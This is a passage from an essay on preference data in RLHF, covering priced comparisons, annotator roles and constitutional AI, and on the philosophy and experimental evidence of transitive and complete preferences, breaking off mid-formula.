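Whitfill and Slocum propose collecting cardinal data, which record how much better a reply is. They ask people what they would pay to replace the worse reply with the better one, since money gives every prompt the same unit. If someone would pay $w$ to replace $y$ with $y'$, training chooses scores that minimise

$$\big(r(x, y') - r(x, y) - w\big)^2$$

Five hired labellers priced more than 25,000 pairs of replies and reported that this took 6% to 10% longer than picking the better reply. No one paid for the replies themselves.

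In the most direct test, two models differed on only three prompts, so a labeller could judge each model as a whole. Over 401 trials, training on prices favoured the model the labeller preferred, or one they considered equally good, 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on rankings. The two methods led to the same choice in 353 trials, which somewhat weakens the case against rankings. In the other 48, prices were right 44 times and rankings 16. If the same person priced the differences and then compared the models, they may have added up their own prices, which would bias the result in favour of that method.

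Training a language model with seven billion parameters gave a less clear result. On new pairs, the version trained on prices favoured the better reply 51.6% of the time and the version trained on rankings 51.1%, both barely above chance. Weighting each pair by its price widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. On differences of style, the version trained on rankings did better, at 66.7% against 55.6%. Prices seem to direct training towards larger improvements, as Whitfill and Slocum intended, but the effect on this model was modest.

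Pricing also reintroduces a problem from Lichtenstein and Slovic's gambling experiments, in which people often chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers priced the difference between two replies they could see side by side, which may reduce such reversals. Still, on a small shared sample, they agreed only about 67% of the time. A rich labeller may also offer more than a poor one for the same improvement. Whitfill and Slocum correct for this by dividing each labeller's prices by the standard deviation of those prices, but this also removes real differences in how much people care.

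Some developers already collect a cruder measure of preference strength. Annotators for early versions of Claude used an eight-point scale that ran from A being much better to B being much better. Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces such answers to a winner and a loser before training.

### Reasons behind preferences

Even a developer who knew exactly how strongly people preferred one reply to another would not know what to do with a new prompt. Someone who prefers the shorter of two replies about tax may like brevity, or may have noticed a mistake in the longer one. Both reasons produce the same label, but they can favour different replies to the next prompt.

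In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so preferences can't be the foundation of alignment. A bare preference for one option could stand for a tendency to choose it, a liking for it or a considered judgement in its favour. They propose modelling decisions in three stages instead. A person first evaluates the options by separate values, such as honesty and humour, then weighs those values against one another, and finally chooses. A reward model's single score loses the reasons for the trade-off. Sometimes the weighing itself fails, as it might for someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and security without political freedom. (Whether a rational person could leave such a choice unranked is a separate dispute.)

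Annotators often judge which reply better meets a standard, such as following the instructions, rather than which one they would personally enjoy. Zhi-Xuan's group calls this a goodness-of-a-kind judgement, since it concerns whether something is good as a summary, say, or as an assistant's reply. On this reading, RLHF already trains models towards the standards of a role, although developers describe it as training on preferences. These judgements can favour different behaviour from personal preferences. Most people might enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but many of them might still judge that it shouldn't reproduce them.

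The paper instead proposes aiming for the standard of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what the user wants and helps with a hard choice without pretending to know the answer. It may put the user's deeper values ahead of an immediate request and may refuse to harm others. The paper accepts ordinary reward models for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people readily trade time against comfort. It also still treats preferences as evidence of what people value.

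### The defence of preferences

Somebody has to write the standard, and a social worker and a libertarian may have very different ideas of a good assistant. Counting people's choices at least makes it harder for designers to impose their own ideas. Zhi-Xuan's group replies that people should find it easier to agree on some norms than on a way to compare everyone's preferences. Where people haven't agreed, developers could use norms that people would hypothetically accept. But whoever works out what people would accept has a lot of power, so designers could still impose their own ideas.

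*The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment* (Pattison, 2025) gives a fuller defence, treating RLHF as an example of non-ideal theory. In political philosophy, this is the approach of reducing injustice without first describing a perfectly just society. In a 2026 article in *Philosophy & Technology*, Pattison argues that local comparisons and continual revision are strengths of preference-based methods, and that starting from an ideal faces two problems. The first is redundancy, since nobody needs a theory of the perfect assistant to see that a correct drug dose is better than a wrong one. The second is the problem of the second best, which arises when part of the ideal cannot be achieved. For example, a perfect assistant would know a user's medical history and give personal advice, but an assistant without that history would do better to give a general warning than to imitate the perfect one.

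This is a good answer to anyone who demands a complete theory before training starts, but it is weaker against errors that annotators share. If they enjoy flattery, as Kirk and colleagues' participants did, a more flattering model looks like an improvement in every round, and the comparisons alone don't show any harm. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) would therefore set minimum standards of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness and let preferences vary only within those limits.

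That paper justifies its minimum standard as what people would want on reflection, which suggests another defence, that the target could be the preferences people would have if they were better informed and had thought more carefully. *Alignment to What?*, a forum post, objects that somebody must decide which conditions count as better. If that decision rests on a preference, the argument is circular, and if it rests on something else, preferences are not the foundation. The objection is convincing as philosophy, but a developer can improve annotation without settling it. For example, almost anyone would agree that letting annotators check the facts before they judge is an improvement.

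### What annotators' judgements count as

The weight a preference deserves also depends on why the developer asked for it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the extension role, they apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. In the evidence role, they provide information about a fact or about a community's views. In the authority role, they have some right to decide, much as a legislature does, even if the designers disagree.

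The annotators' verdict is itself the target only when they act as the authority. In their other roles, the target is the designers' judgement, the fact or the community's opinion, and a ranking is a way of measuring it. The meaning of a disagreement between annotators, or of a majority cycle, therefore depends on which role they have.

| Role of annotators | Example | Disagreement | Majority cycle |
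|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | Should the tone be excited or neutral? | Error, which designers can overrule | Unclear instructions, or designers who are inconsistent themselves |
| Give evidence about a fact | Is this drug dose correct? | Error, which more or better-informed annotators can reduce | At least one majority is wrong |
| Give evidence about a community | Is this song lyric offensive? | A real division, best recorded as a percentage | A real feature of the community's opinion |
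| Exercise authority | Should the model take a position on a disputed election? | A dispute to settle by a fair procedure | No decision until the procedure breaks the cycle |

The roles also matter when one annotator picks A in March and B in April. If the question is about a drug dose, at least one answer is wrong, and the developer should trust that annotator a little less. If the annotator has authority, the second answer may be a change of mind. In that case the developer shouldn't average the two answers, just as a legislature wouldn't average a member's old and new votes.

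Developers have given human preferences different roles, not always explicitly. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences" and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Coyne classes a 2022 Anthropic project as evidence. Its researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't select them for agreement, but they also discussed hard cases with annotators in a shared chat, which made the evidence less independent.

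Some combinations are self-defeating. For example, a developer can't claim that annotators speak for the public while removing those who disagree with the company. Coyne warns that such a claim could also appear to shift responsibility for a harmful model onto people who never controlled it. When instructions are vague, an annotator who must choose the more "harmless" reply may apply company policy, public opinion or their own conscience. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why annotators so often disagree.

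Authority is the hardest role to justify. Coyne thinks annotators could have authority only as a random or representative group whose decisions the designers had agreed to respect, so five hired labellers would not qualify. Whitfill and Slocum avoid the problem by taking the developer's own preferences as the target, which makes their labellers an extension of the developer.

Coyne recommends separate annotation for separate questions, so that designers might settle the tone while a representative panel decides how to handle disputed politics. This is sensible, but the model still gives a single reply, so somebody has to weigh a better tone against a less accurate answer, and Coyne leaves open how. Separate rankings of tone and accuracy have no common unit, just as the rankings of speeches and formulas had none.

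### Where human rankings remain

Developers can now train models without asking people to rank every pair of replies. In constitutional AI, people write principles and a language model uses them to compare replies. Coyne reports that in initial studies, AI feedback performed about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better, and cost much less. People's judgement enters mainly through the choice of principles. If designers choose them, the model extends the designers' judgement. In a variant called collective constitutional AI, a representative group of the public chooses them, which gives that group some authority. Written principles don't settle every trade-off. Honesty and kindness may favour different replies to someone who shares a bad poem, and listing both principles doesn't show how much of one to give up for the other.

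Automatic checks already replace preferences in much of mathematics and code, and they can also produce comparisons without annotators. In Lambert's example, a model is asked to describe the ocean in lowercase letters, and a program can check which reply complied. Human rankings remain useful for questions such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder.

Preference comparisons also remain important for choosing between finished models. Arena, which runs the leaderboard once called Chatbot Arena, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, roughly eight months after it began selling comparison tests to businesses. Gölz and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena fits a single Bradley-Terry model to votes from people with different tastes and tasks. The highest-ranked chatbot may therefore not be the one that serves its users best on average.

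## Should preferences be complete and transitive?

Preferences that don't form a ranking are hard to learn from. Whether it is also a fault to hold them is an older question in ethics and decision theory. If someone calmly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we could treat the cycle as a mistake or as a considered judgement that no ranking can express. The same goes for someone who refuses to say which of two careers is better. How often people choose in cycles is a separate question, since rationality might require something that few people manage.

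### The money pump

The classic argument for transitivity comes from Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*. A cynical department head offers a certain Mr. S. three jobs:

- A: full professor at $5,000 a year
- B: associate professor at $5,500
- C: assistant professor at $6,000

Mr. S. prefers A to B because the extra prestige outweighs $500, and B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A, because an extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. Each judgement sounds sensible on its own, but together they leave him unable to choose, because he would prefer another job to whichever one he picks.

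They also let the department head take his money. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, sets each bribe at $20 and starts from job A:

1. Mr. S. pays $20 to exchange A for C.
2. He pays $20 to exchange C for B.
3. He pays $20 to exchange B for A.

He now has the job he started with and is $60 poorer, and the department head can begin again.

The pump works only if Mr. S. will pay something for every exchange he prefers, however much he has already paid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that this assumption is controversial. Gustafsson defends it by arguing that anyone who prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, and so should give up at least a little of something they care about to get it.

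A person who looks ahead can escape this version. Suppose Mr. S. knows all three offers in advance. He can see that he would accept the last one, so accepting the second would leave him with A and $60 poorer. Refusing the second would leave him with C and only $20 poorer, which he prefers. He therefore buys only C, and he isn't exploited, because he has paid for a job he likes better than A.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, answer with a different set of offers. Mr. S. again starts with A and knows everything in advance:

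1. He can pay $20 to keep A, and the offers stop.
2. If he refuses, he can exchange A for B at no charge, and the offers stop.
3. If he refuses that too, he can exchange A for C at no charge.

At the third offer he would take C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A less $20. He prefers A to B by more than $20, so he pays, although he could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer. This time he loses the money because he looks ahead. An older pump also worked on people with foresight, but only on the assumption that they would trust themselves to choose rationally even after an irrational choice. Here Mr. S. pays at the first offer and the offers end, so the argument requires only that he stay rational as long as he has made no mistake.

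Mr. S. could instead resolve at the start to refuse every offer. Gustafsson replies that at the third offer he would hold A and be offered C, which he prefers, and his earlier plan gives him no reason to refuse. This reply depends on the principle that only the options still open should matter to a choice. People who value keeping their resolutions may reject that principle, but they then have to explain why Mr. S. should refuse a better job when he would lose nothing by accepting it.

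Few people will meet such a department head. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant, because whether someone's preferences are rational shouldn't depend on whom they happen to meet. A reader who cares only about likely losses will find the argument much less worrying.

### "Better than" and its logic

The philosopher John Broome argues that "better than" is transitive by its logic, just as "heavier than" is. If a piano is heavier than a chair and the chair is heavier than a feather, nobody needs to weigh the piano against the feather. So on his view, someone who says that A is better than B, B better than C and C better than A is wrong about at least one of the three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Davidson made a related argument about preference in 1976. If "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what it meant to measure length with a number, and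 Davidson thought we should interpret "preferred to" so that it is transitive too.

Broome's claim is about what is better, and people can prefer things without thinking them better. It is therefore an objection to cyclic preferences only if those preferences are supposed to follow judgements of value.

Both defences also need a rule for what counts as the same option. In an example Gustafsson discusses, someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. Offered a choice between home and the mountains, they choose the mountains, because staying at home would then be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle unless staying at home as a coward is a different option from simply staying at home. But if any difference in the alternatives made a new option, nobody could violate transitivity. Gustafsson would separate two outcomes only when it is rational to care about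 the difference between them. It is rational to care about cowardice, but somebody has to make that judgement, so transitivity can't be a purely formal requirement.

### Spectrum arguments

Rachels (1998) argues that "better than" is not transitive at all. The argument uses a sequence of pains, each of which a single person would suffer. Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, quotes it:

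| Outcome | Duration | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 year | excruciating agony |
| B | 100 years | slightly less intense than A |
| C | 10,000 years | slightly less intense than B |
| D | 1 million years | slightly less intense than C |
| … | … | … |
| Y | $10^{48}$ years | mild |
| Z | $10^{50}$ years | slightly milder than Y |

B seems worse than A, because suffering for a hundred times as long outweighs a slight reduction in intensity. C seems worse than B for the same reason, and so on through the 25 steps. If "worse than" is transitive, Z must be worse than A. But Rachels judges Z to be better, since mild pain of any length is preferable to a year of agony. Larry Temkin gives a similar sequence that starts with two years of torture, doubles the duration at each step, and ends with a life of thousands of years with an annoying hangnail.

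Rachels explains this by arguing that pains of hugely different intensity differ in kind, so duration can decide between neighbours in the sequence but not between its two ends. *Rethinking the Good* (Temkin 2014) traces the dispute to the question of whether an outcome's goodness depends only on its own features or also on what we compare it with. If it depends on the comparison, the considerations that make B worse than A need not be the ones that matter when we compare A with Z.

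Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve object that the sequence might never reach mild pain, just as Achilles never seems to catch the tortoise in Zeno's paradox. If agony has an intensity of 101 and mild pain an intensity of 1, a sequence that runs 101, 51, 34.3, 26, 21 and so on gets ever closer to 1 without reaching it. Carlson replies that we can make all the steps equal. Reductions of 4 reach mild pain in 25 steps, and each still seems small enough for a much longer duration to outweigh it. People can also distinguish only a limited number of pain levels, which rules out endlessly shrinking steps.

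Others deny that Z is better than A. The universe is only about $1.4 \times 10^{10}$ years old, and nobody can imagine $10^{50}$ years of anything. Someone who says they would prefer Z may be thinking of a long life with a mild ache. Temkin's durations look easier to grasp, but if ten doublings turn two years into about 2,000, each step has to cover around a tenth of the distance from torture to a hangnail, which is hardly a slight reduction. Fifty doublings allow smaller steps but turn two years into about two quadrillion. The argument needs either large steps or unimaginably long durations, and both make our intuitions less reliable.

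One can also accept that value depends on comparison and keep transitivity. In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield considers a fine meal whose value depends partly on which other meals were available. One way to keep transitivity is to treat an omelette eaten when lobster was on offer as a different outcome from the same omelette eaten when it wasn't. This works if it is reasonable to care about the missed lobster. It helps less with the pains, because a year of agony seems just as bad whatever the alternative was.

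None of these answers identifies the step where the reasoning goes wrong. Warren Quinn's "self-torturer" shows why that step is hard to find. A person wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week they may turn it up by one in return for $10,000, but they can never turn it down. Each increase adds a negligible amount of pain. Every step looks worth taking, yet someone who took them all might gladly give up the $10 million to be back at 0.

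### Differences too small to notice

Indifference can fail to be transitive for the more ordinary reason that people can't notice very small differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes 1,000 cups of coffee, the first with no sugar and each of the others with one more grain than the cup before it. Someone who likes unsweetened coffee can't taste a difference of one grain, so they consider each cup as good as the next, but they prefer the first cup to the last.

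Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, builds a theory for people whose discrimination is limited in this way. In its simplest form, a person prefers one option to another only when the difference in value exceeds a threshold $\delta$:

$$A \succ B \quad\text{exactly when}\quad u(A) - u(B) > \delta$$

Suppose each grain lowers a cup's value by 1, and the drinker prefers one cup to another only when its value is more than 100 higher. The drinker is then indifferent between 0 and 60 grains, and between 60 and 120, but prefers 0 to 120. Strict preference remains transitive, because two differences of more than 100 add up to more than 200. The scores still put the cups in the right order, but the drinker's verdicts of "equally good" don't show that order.

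Davidson and colleagues still consider this irrational. If someone thought neighbouring cups equally good, they should be willing to swap the first for the second, the second for the third, and so on, until they held the worst cup. They must therefore accept that some neighbouring cups differ in value, even if they can't tell which. Gustafsson adds that we can detect small differences indirectly. The cups with 0 and 60 grains taste the same, but only the cup with 0 tastes different from the cup with 120, so the first two must differ.

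Unnoticed differences can even produce a cycle when something else breaks the ties. Another of Gustafsson's coffee drinkers can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so in those cases they choose less sugar for their health. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they prefer three. They therefore prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

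### Options that resist comparison

Joseph Raz's best-known example concerns someone who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other. If the legal career paid $1,000 a year more, it would be better than before, but it still wouldn't seem better than the musical one. If the original careers had been equally good, the extra money would have made the legal career better. So neither career is better, and they aren't equally good either. Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. The extra $1,000 rules out a tie, but someone with no opinion could respond to it in the same way as someone who has thought hard and concluded that neither career is better.

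Raz calls such options incommensurable and thinks that some relationships depend on their being so. For example, someone who offers you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month has insulted you. Raz thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of being a companion. He does not think that companionship is worth more than money, because that would mean anyone who chose the money was acting against reason. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

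Chang thinks the options in a hard choice are often "on a par", a fourth relation in addition to better, worse and equally good. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and their fields differ too much for them to have been exactly equal. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. We can compare the last sculptor with Mozart, and a small difference in creativity shouldn't make comparison impossible, so we can compare Michelangelo with Mozart too. This reasoning resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, so critics have some reason to distrust it.

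Parity could also answer spectrum arguments. If two neighbouring pains in Rachels's sequence were on a par, it would not follow that Z is worse than A. But the two would have to remain on a par however long the milder pain lasted. Chang admits that this is generally implausible, since a large enough salary would eventually make one career better than another, but thinks it may be true in sequences of this kind.

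Broome's explanation is that comparisons are vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle it. Similarly, there may be no definite answer to whether law is better than music, worse or equally good. This explanation avoids adding a new relation, although critics have found counterexamples to the principle behind his main argument for vagueness. Other philosophers think that one career really is better and we don't know which. Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl argue from the logic of comparatives that, of any two things, one must be at least as good as the other. They extend Broome's kind of reasoning from transitivity to completeness, but they have to overcome the strong impression that the lawyer's extra $1,000 doesn't settle which career is better.

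### Utility without completeness

Economists have shown that a theory of rational choice doesn't have to assume completeness. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard theory gives each outcome a utility and ranks gambles by their average utility. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) builds a parallel theory for people who can't compare every pair of options. It always gives a preferred option a higher utility, but people don't necessarily prefer the option with the higher utility. Aumann (1964) corrected two of the theorems, which need stronger conditions than the original paper stated.

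A later paper, *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2002), uses a whole set of utility functions, $U$. One option is at least as good as another when every function in the set agrees:

$$A \succeq B \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \mathbb{E}[u(A)] \ge \mathbb{E}[u(B)] \ \text{ for every } u \in U$$

Suppose a person has two utility functions, one that emphasises security and one that emphasises fulfilment.

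| Career | Security | Fulfilment |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 5 |
| Better-paid law | 9 | 5 |
| Music | 5 | 8 |
| Teaching | 7 | 7 |

Better-paid law is better than law, but neither is comparable with music, just as in Raz's example. The person can still make some choices that involve law and music. For example, tossing a coin between them gives an average of 6.5 on both functions, so teaching is better than the toss. The person's preferences are incomplete but still transitive, because if A scores at least as high as B on every function, and B at least as high as C, then A scores at least as high as C on every function.

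### Why the case for completeness is weaker

If someone's preferences among three jobs form a cycle, each job is worse than another, so they can't choose one without preferring a different one. If two careers are incommensurable, neither is worse than the other, and on many accounts either is a reasonable choice. People also rarely need a complete ranking. Someone who prefers one of five objects to the rest doesn't have to rank the other four, and Hansson finds in *Decision theoretic foundations for axioms of rational preference* that guiding a single decision requires much less than completeness and transitivity. Even Davidson and colleagues, who include completeness among their axioms, ask whether it makes sense to compare the *Venus de Milo* with *Don Giovanni*. They avoid the problem by applying the axiom only to sets of options that people can compare.

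Money pumps also work less well as an argument for completeness. Suppose someone exchanges a job offer in law for one in music, and then exchanges the music offer for the same legal job at $20 a year less. They didn't prefer either exchange to keeping what they had, but neither seemed wrong, and they now have a worse version of what they started with. But as Gustafsson acknowledges, nothing forces them to make the second exchange, and they might just as reasonably keep the job in music.

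Gustafsson therefore designs a pump that does force payment. The person starts with law, and a few dollars can't settle their choice between law and music:

1. They can pay $20 to keep law, and the offers stop.
2. If they refuse, they can pay $40 to keep law, and the offers stop.
3. If they refuse that, they can exchange law for music, and the offers stop.
4. If they refuse that too, they can exchange law for music less $20.

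At the fourth offer they might choose either option. Refusing the third offer risks leaving them with music less $20, with no chance of anything they prefer to music, so a cautious person would accept music. The second offer is then a choice between law less $40 and music, and again they might choose either. Refusing the first offer risks losing $40 instead of $20, with no chance of anything they prefer to law less $20, so a cautious person would accept it and pay $20 to keep a job they could have kept for free.

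But this person can escape by planning to refuse every offer. They don't prefer any of the offers to law, so they can follow the plan without acting against a preference. Mr. S. can't do this, because his plan would require him to turn down C while holding A. Gustafsson accepts that a requirement to stick to plans unless one prefers to abandon them would block the argument for completeness, though not the one against cycles. But he sees nothing irrational in abandoning a plan one doesn't prefer to follow. Even if Gustafsson is right about that, a person with incomplete preferences can easily keep their money. The argument for completeness also needs more premises, ten by Gustafsson's count, compared with six for the argument against cycles.

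The weakness also affects the case for transitivity, because Gustafsson's argument for full transitivity assumes completeness. Without that assumption, his money pumps still rule out cycles, but they don't rule out the preferences of someone who prefers A to B and B to C but can't compare A with C.

### When someone reports a cycle or declines to compare

If the money-pump argument or Broome's view is correct, a person who reports a cycle has made at least one mistake, but neither shows which judgements are wrong. Mr. S. could restore a ranking by deciding that $1,000 doesn't outweigh the difference in rank, or that $500 does outweigh a single step. The sensible response is to show him all three judgements and let him reconsider, because an outsider who reversed one of them could easily pick the wrong one.

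Some reported cycles aren't really cycles. As Davidson and colleagues point out, Mr. S. may have changed his mind between comparisons. The options may also have changed. Staying at home, for example, is a different option when the alternative is mountaineering. If someone judges each option in a series to be as good as the next but prefers one end of the series to the other, some differences may just have been too small to notice. In that case, comparing the two ends directly is more informative.

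Rachels and Temkin would accept that some cycles can survive all these checks. They think a person who ranks the pains in a cycle may be right about every comparison. If so, there is no ranking to recover, and persuading the person to give up one of their judgements would replace a true belief with a false one.

A refusal to compare has more possible explanations, and they call for different responses.

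| Why the person declines | What could help | If they must choose |
|---|---|---|
| They haven't thought about it yet | Time to compare the options | Their answer may change once they have thought |
| They lack relevant facts | More information | They are guessing at a right answer |
| The comparison is vague | A more precise question, such as which career pays better | There may be no definite answer about which choice is right |
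| The options are on a par | Nothing is missing | Either choice is justified, and they can then commit to it |
| The options are incomparable | Nothing is missing | Raz would call either choice justified, but Chang would call neither justified |

Gustafsson takes completeness to require only that people would reach a verdict if they compared the options, so he would not count someone who hasn't thought about it as having incomplete preferences. In his view, someone who has compared them and still has no verdict would be irrational. Wlodek Rabinowicz's account of parity is more lenient. Two options are on a par when it is rational to prefer either one, so one person could choose law and another music without either being mistaken. Recording a refusal to choose as a tie would misrepresent most people who refuse, because it would imply that an extra $1,000 a year for law should be enough to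 make them choose it.

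## Are one person's preferences transitive?

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes invented Mr. S. to make a point about rationality. He preferred the first of three jobs to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Psychologists and economists have since looked for real people with cyclic preferences, and still disagree about how many they have found.

### Partners, gambles and applicants

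May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued from experimental evidence that utility theory cannot describe many people's preferences even approximately. Participants chose between possible marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and some participants' choices formed a cycle. But each person compared each pair only once, so a single careless answer could have produced a cycle.

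Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, asked people to repeat their choices many times and designed the options to produce cycles. There were five gambles, each with a single prize:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

The cards showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in the odds were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore them and choose the larger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the table, but to choose the better odds when the gambles were far apart.

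Eighteen Harvard students took a preliminary test, and Tversky invited back the eight whose answers already showed this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose between each pair of gambles 20 times. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight participants' majority choices formed cycles, and the violations were significant for five by Tversky's statistical test. One participant described choosing by the prize when the gambles differed slightly and by the odds when they differed a lot. Asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, the participant replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

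Tversky calls this rule a lexicographic semiorder. A person following it chooses by the most important quality when the options differ enough on it, and by a second quality otherwise. Gustafsson's coffee drinker followed a similar rule, choosing the cup with less sugar for health reasons whenever two cups tasted the same.

In a second experiment, 36 students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky again kept only the students who showed the expected pattern, in this case 15, and built new sets of five applicants around the difference in ability that each student seemed to ignore. About 31% of the possible groups of three applicants formed cycles, compared with 20% under the best-fitting transitive model. Random guessing would give 25%, because two of the eight possible sets of answers to three comparisons are cycles.

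Because Tversky selected the participants in advance, "five out of eight" is weak evidence of how common cyclic choices are in general. The main experiments still support the claim that some people choose in cycles, since they used fresh choices. The results also depended on the gambles. Of 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern in a short test with the original gambles, but only six did when Tversky doubled the steps in the odds, and eight did when he made the steps between prizes smaller.

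### Cycles without a cyclic preference

People who make mistakes will sometimes choose in cycles even if their preferences form a ranking. Tversky tried to allow for this by defining a person's preferred option as the one they choose more than half the time. He then tested weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that these majority choices contain no cycles. The test works if each person has one fixed ranking and makes mistakes less than half the time, but it can fail if the ranking varies.

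*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates this with a doctoral student who meets an adviser three times a week. Each time, the student offers a choice of two places from the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). The adviser always picks the closer one, but teaches in a different building each day.

| Day | Closest | Second | Farthest |
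|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A | B | C |
| Wednesday | B | C | A |
| Friday | C | A | B |

Over many weeks, the adviser chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, B over C two-thirds of the time, and C over A two-thirds of the time. These are the same majorities as in the example of the lawyer, the landlord and the tenant, with days in place of people. The adviser violates weak stochastic transitivity, although each choice follows the adviser's ranking that day.

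### The triangle inequality

A different condition holds for anyone who always chooses by some ranking, however often the ranking changes. Suppose that at a given moment the adviser prefers C to A. The adviser must then also prefer B to A, or C to B, or both, because a ranking with A above B and B above C would put A above C. The chance of preferring C to A therefore can't exceed the other two chances added together:

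$$P(C \succ A) \le P(B \succ A) + P(C \succ B)$$

Replacing each probability with one minus its opposite gives the triangle inequality:

$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) - P(A \succ C) \le 1$$

Regenwetter and colleagues compare the first adviser with a second one, who looks more consistent.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
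| First adviser | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Violated | Satisfied: the sum is 1 |
| Second adviser | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Satisfied | Violated: the sum is 1.1 |

No mixture of rankings could produce the second adviser's choices. If someone's choices come from a mixture of rankings, and they choose B over A 10% of the time and C over B 10% of the time, they must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model is stricter and requires about 99%.

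If there are at most five options and the person can't decline to choose, the inequality is also sufficient. When every group of three options satisfies it in every order, some mixture of rankings would produce exactly the observed percentages.

A person's choices can pass this test and still be unsuitable for a reward model. The first adviser passes, but no single score for each meeting place could represent those majorities. A model would also need the day as an input, and could then learn a separate ranking for each day. An annotator whose ranking depends on mood or what they have just read creates the same problem, and the dataset is unlikely to record either.

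### Few violations beyond chance

Regenwetter and colleagues applied the triangle inequality to more than 20 earlier studies. Of 107 datasets that pooled many people's choices, 12 violated it, but only four of the violations were statistically significant. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about five by chance. But a few people with cyclic preferences could easily go unnoticed in pooled data, so data on individuals are more informative.

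In Tversky's gambling experiment, six of the eight participants violated the inequality, but only one violation was statistically significant. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had already found in 1985 that Tversky's original test was faulty, and that a corrected version left only one significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that there are three when more accurate methods are used.

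For their own experiment, Regenwetter and colleagues recruited 18 students without screening them first. The students chose among three sets of gambles: an updated version of Tversky's, five with equal average payoffs, and five with prizes such as film rentals and paperbacks. They saw every pair in each set 20 times, with other gambles in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. Only two of the 54 resulting sets of choices violated the inequality significantly. That is no more than chance would produce, but both came from the same student, which is harder to explain by chance.

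The test is reasonably sensitive. In simulations with 1,000 randomly chosen sets of probabilities that violated the inequality, it detected the violation 77% of the time. But this average is a poor guide to its chance of detecting a slight violation.

### Separating errors from true preferences

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence for Tversky's cycles is weak but objects to the triangle inequality as a test. Suppose a person answers all three comparisons in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds they choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 they choose the reverse cycle. Every round is intransitive, but the percentages pass:

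$$0.66 + 0.66 - 0.34 = 0.98$$

These percentages are almost identical to those of the first adviser, who never had a cyclic preference. A researcher can tell the two people apart only by looking at which answers occur together in a round.

Regenwetter and colleagues also assumed that each choice was independent of the others. Birnbaum checked this in their data by comparing each student's answers across the 20 rounds. For 15 of the 18 students, answers from rounds close together matched better than answers from rounds far apart, so their preferences seem to have drifted during the experiment.

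A third objection is that a pure mixture of rankings doesn't allow for mistakes. When choosing between an even chance of $95 or $12 and an even chance of $84 or $10, a few people pick the second gamble, even though both of its payoffs are lower. They presumably misread something or pressed the wrong button, but under the mixture model their choice counts as a real preference.

Birnbaum's alternative is the true-and-error model. It assumes that a person has fixed preferences within a round, which may or may not be transitive, and makes independent errors when reporting them. Asking each question twice in the same round reveals the error rate. If a person truly prefers A to B with probability $p$ and gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, then

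$$\begin{aligned}
P(\text{A both times}) &= p(1-e)^2 + (1-p)e^2 \\
P(\text{different answers}) &= 2e(1-e)
\end{aligned}$$

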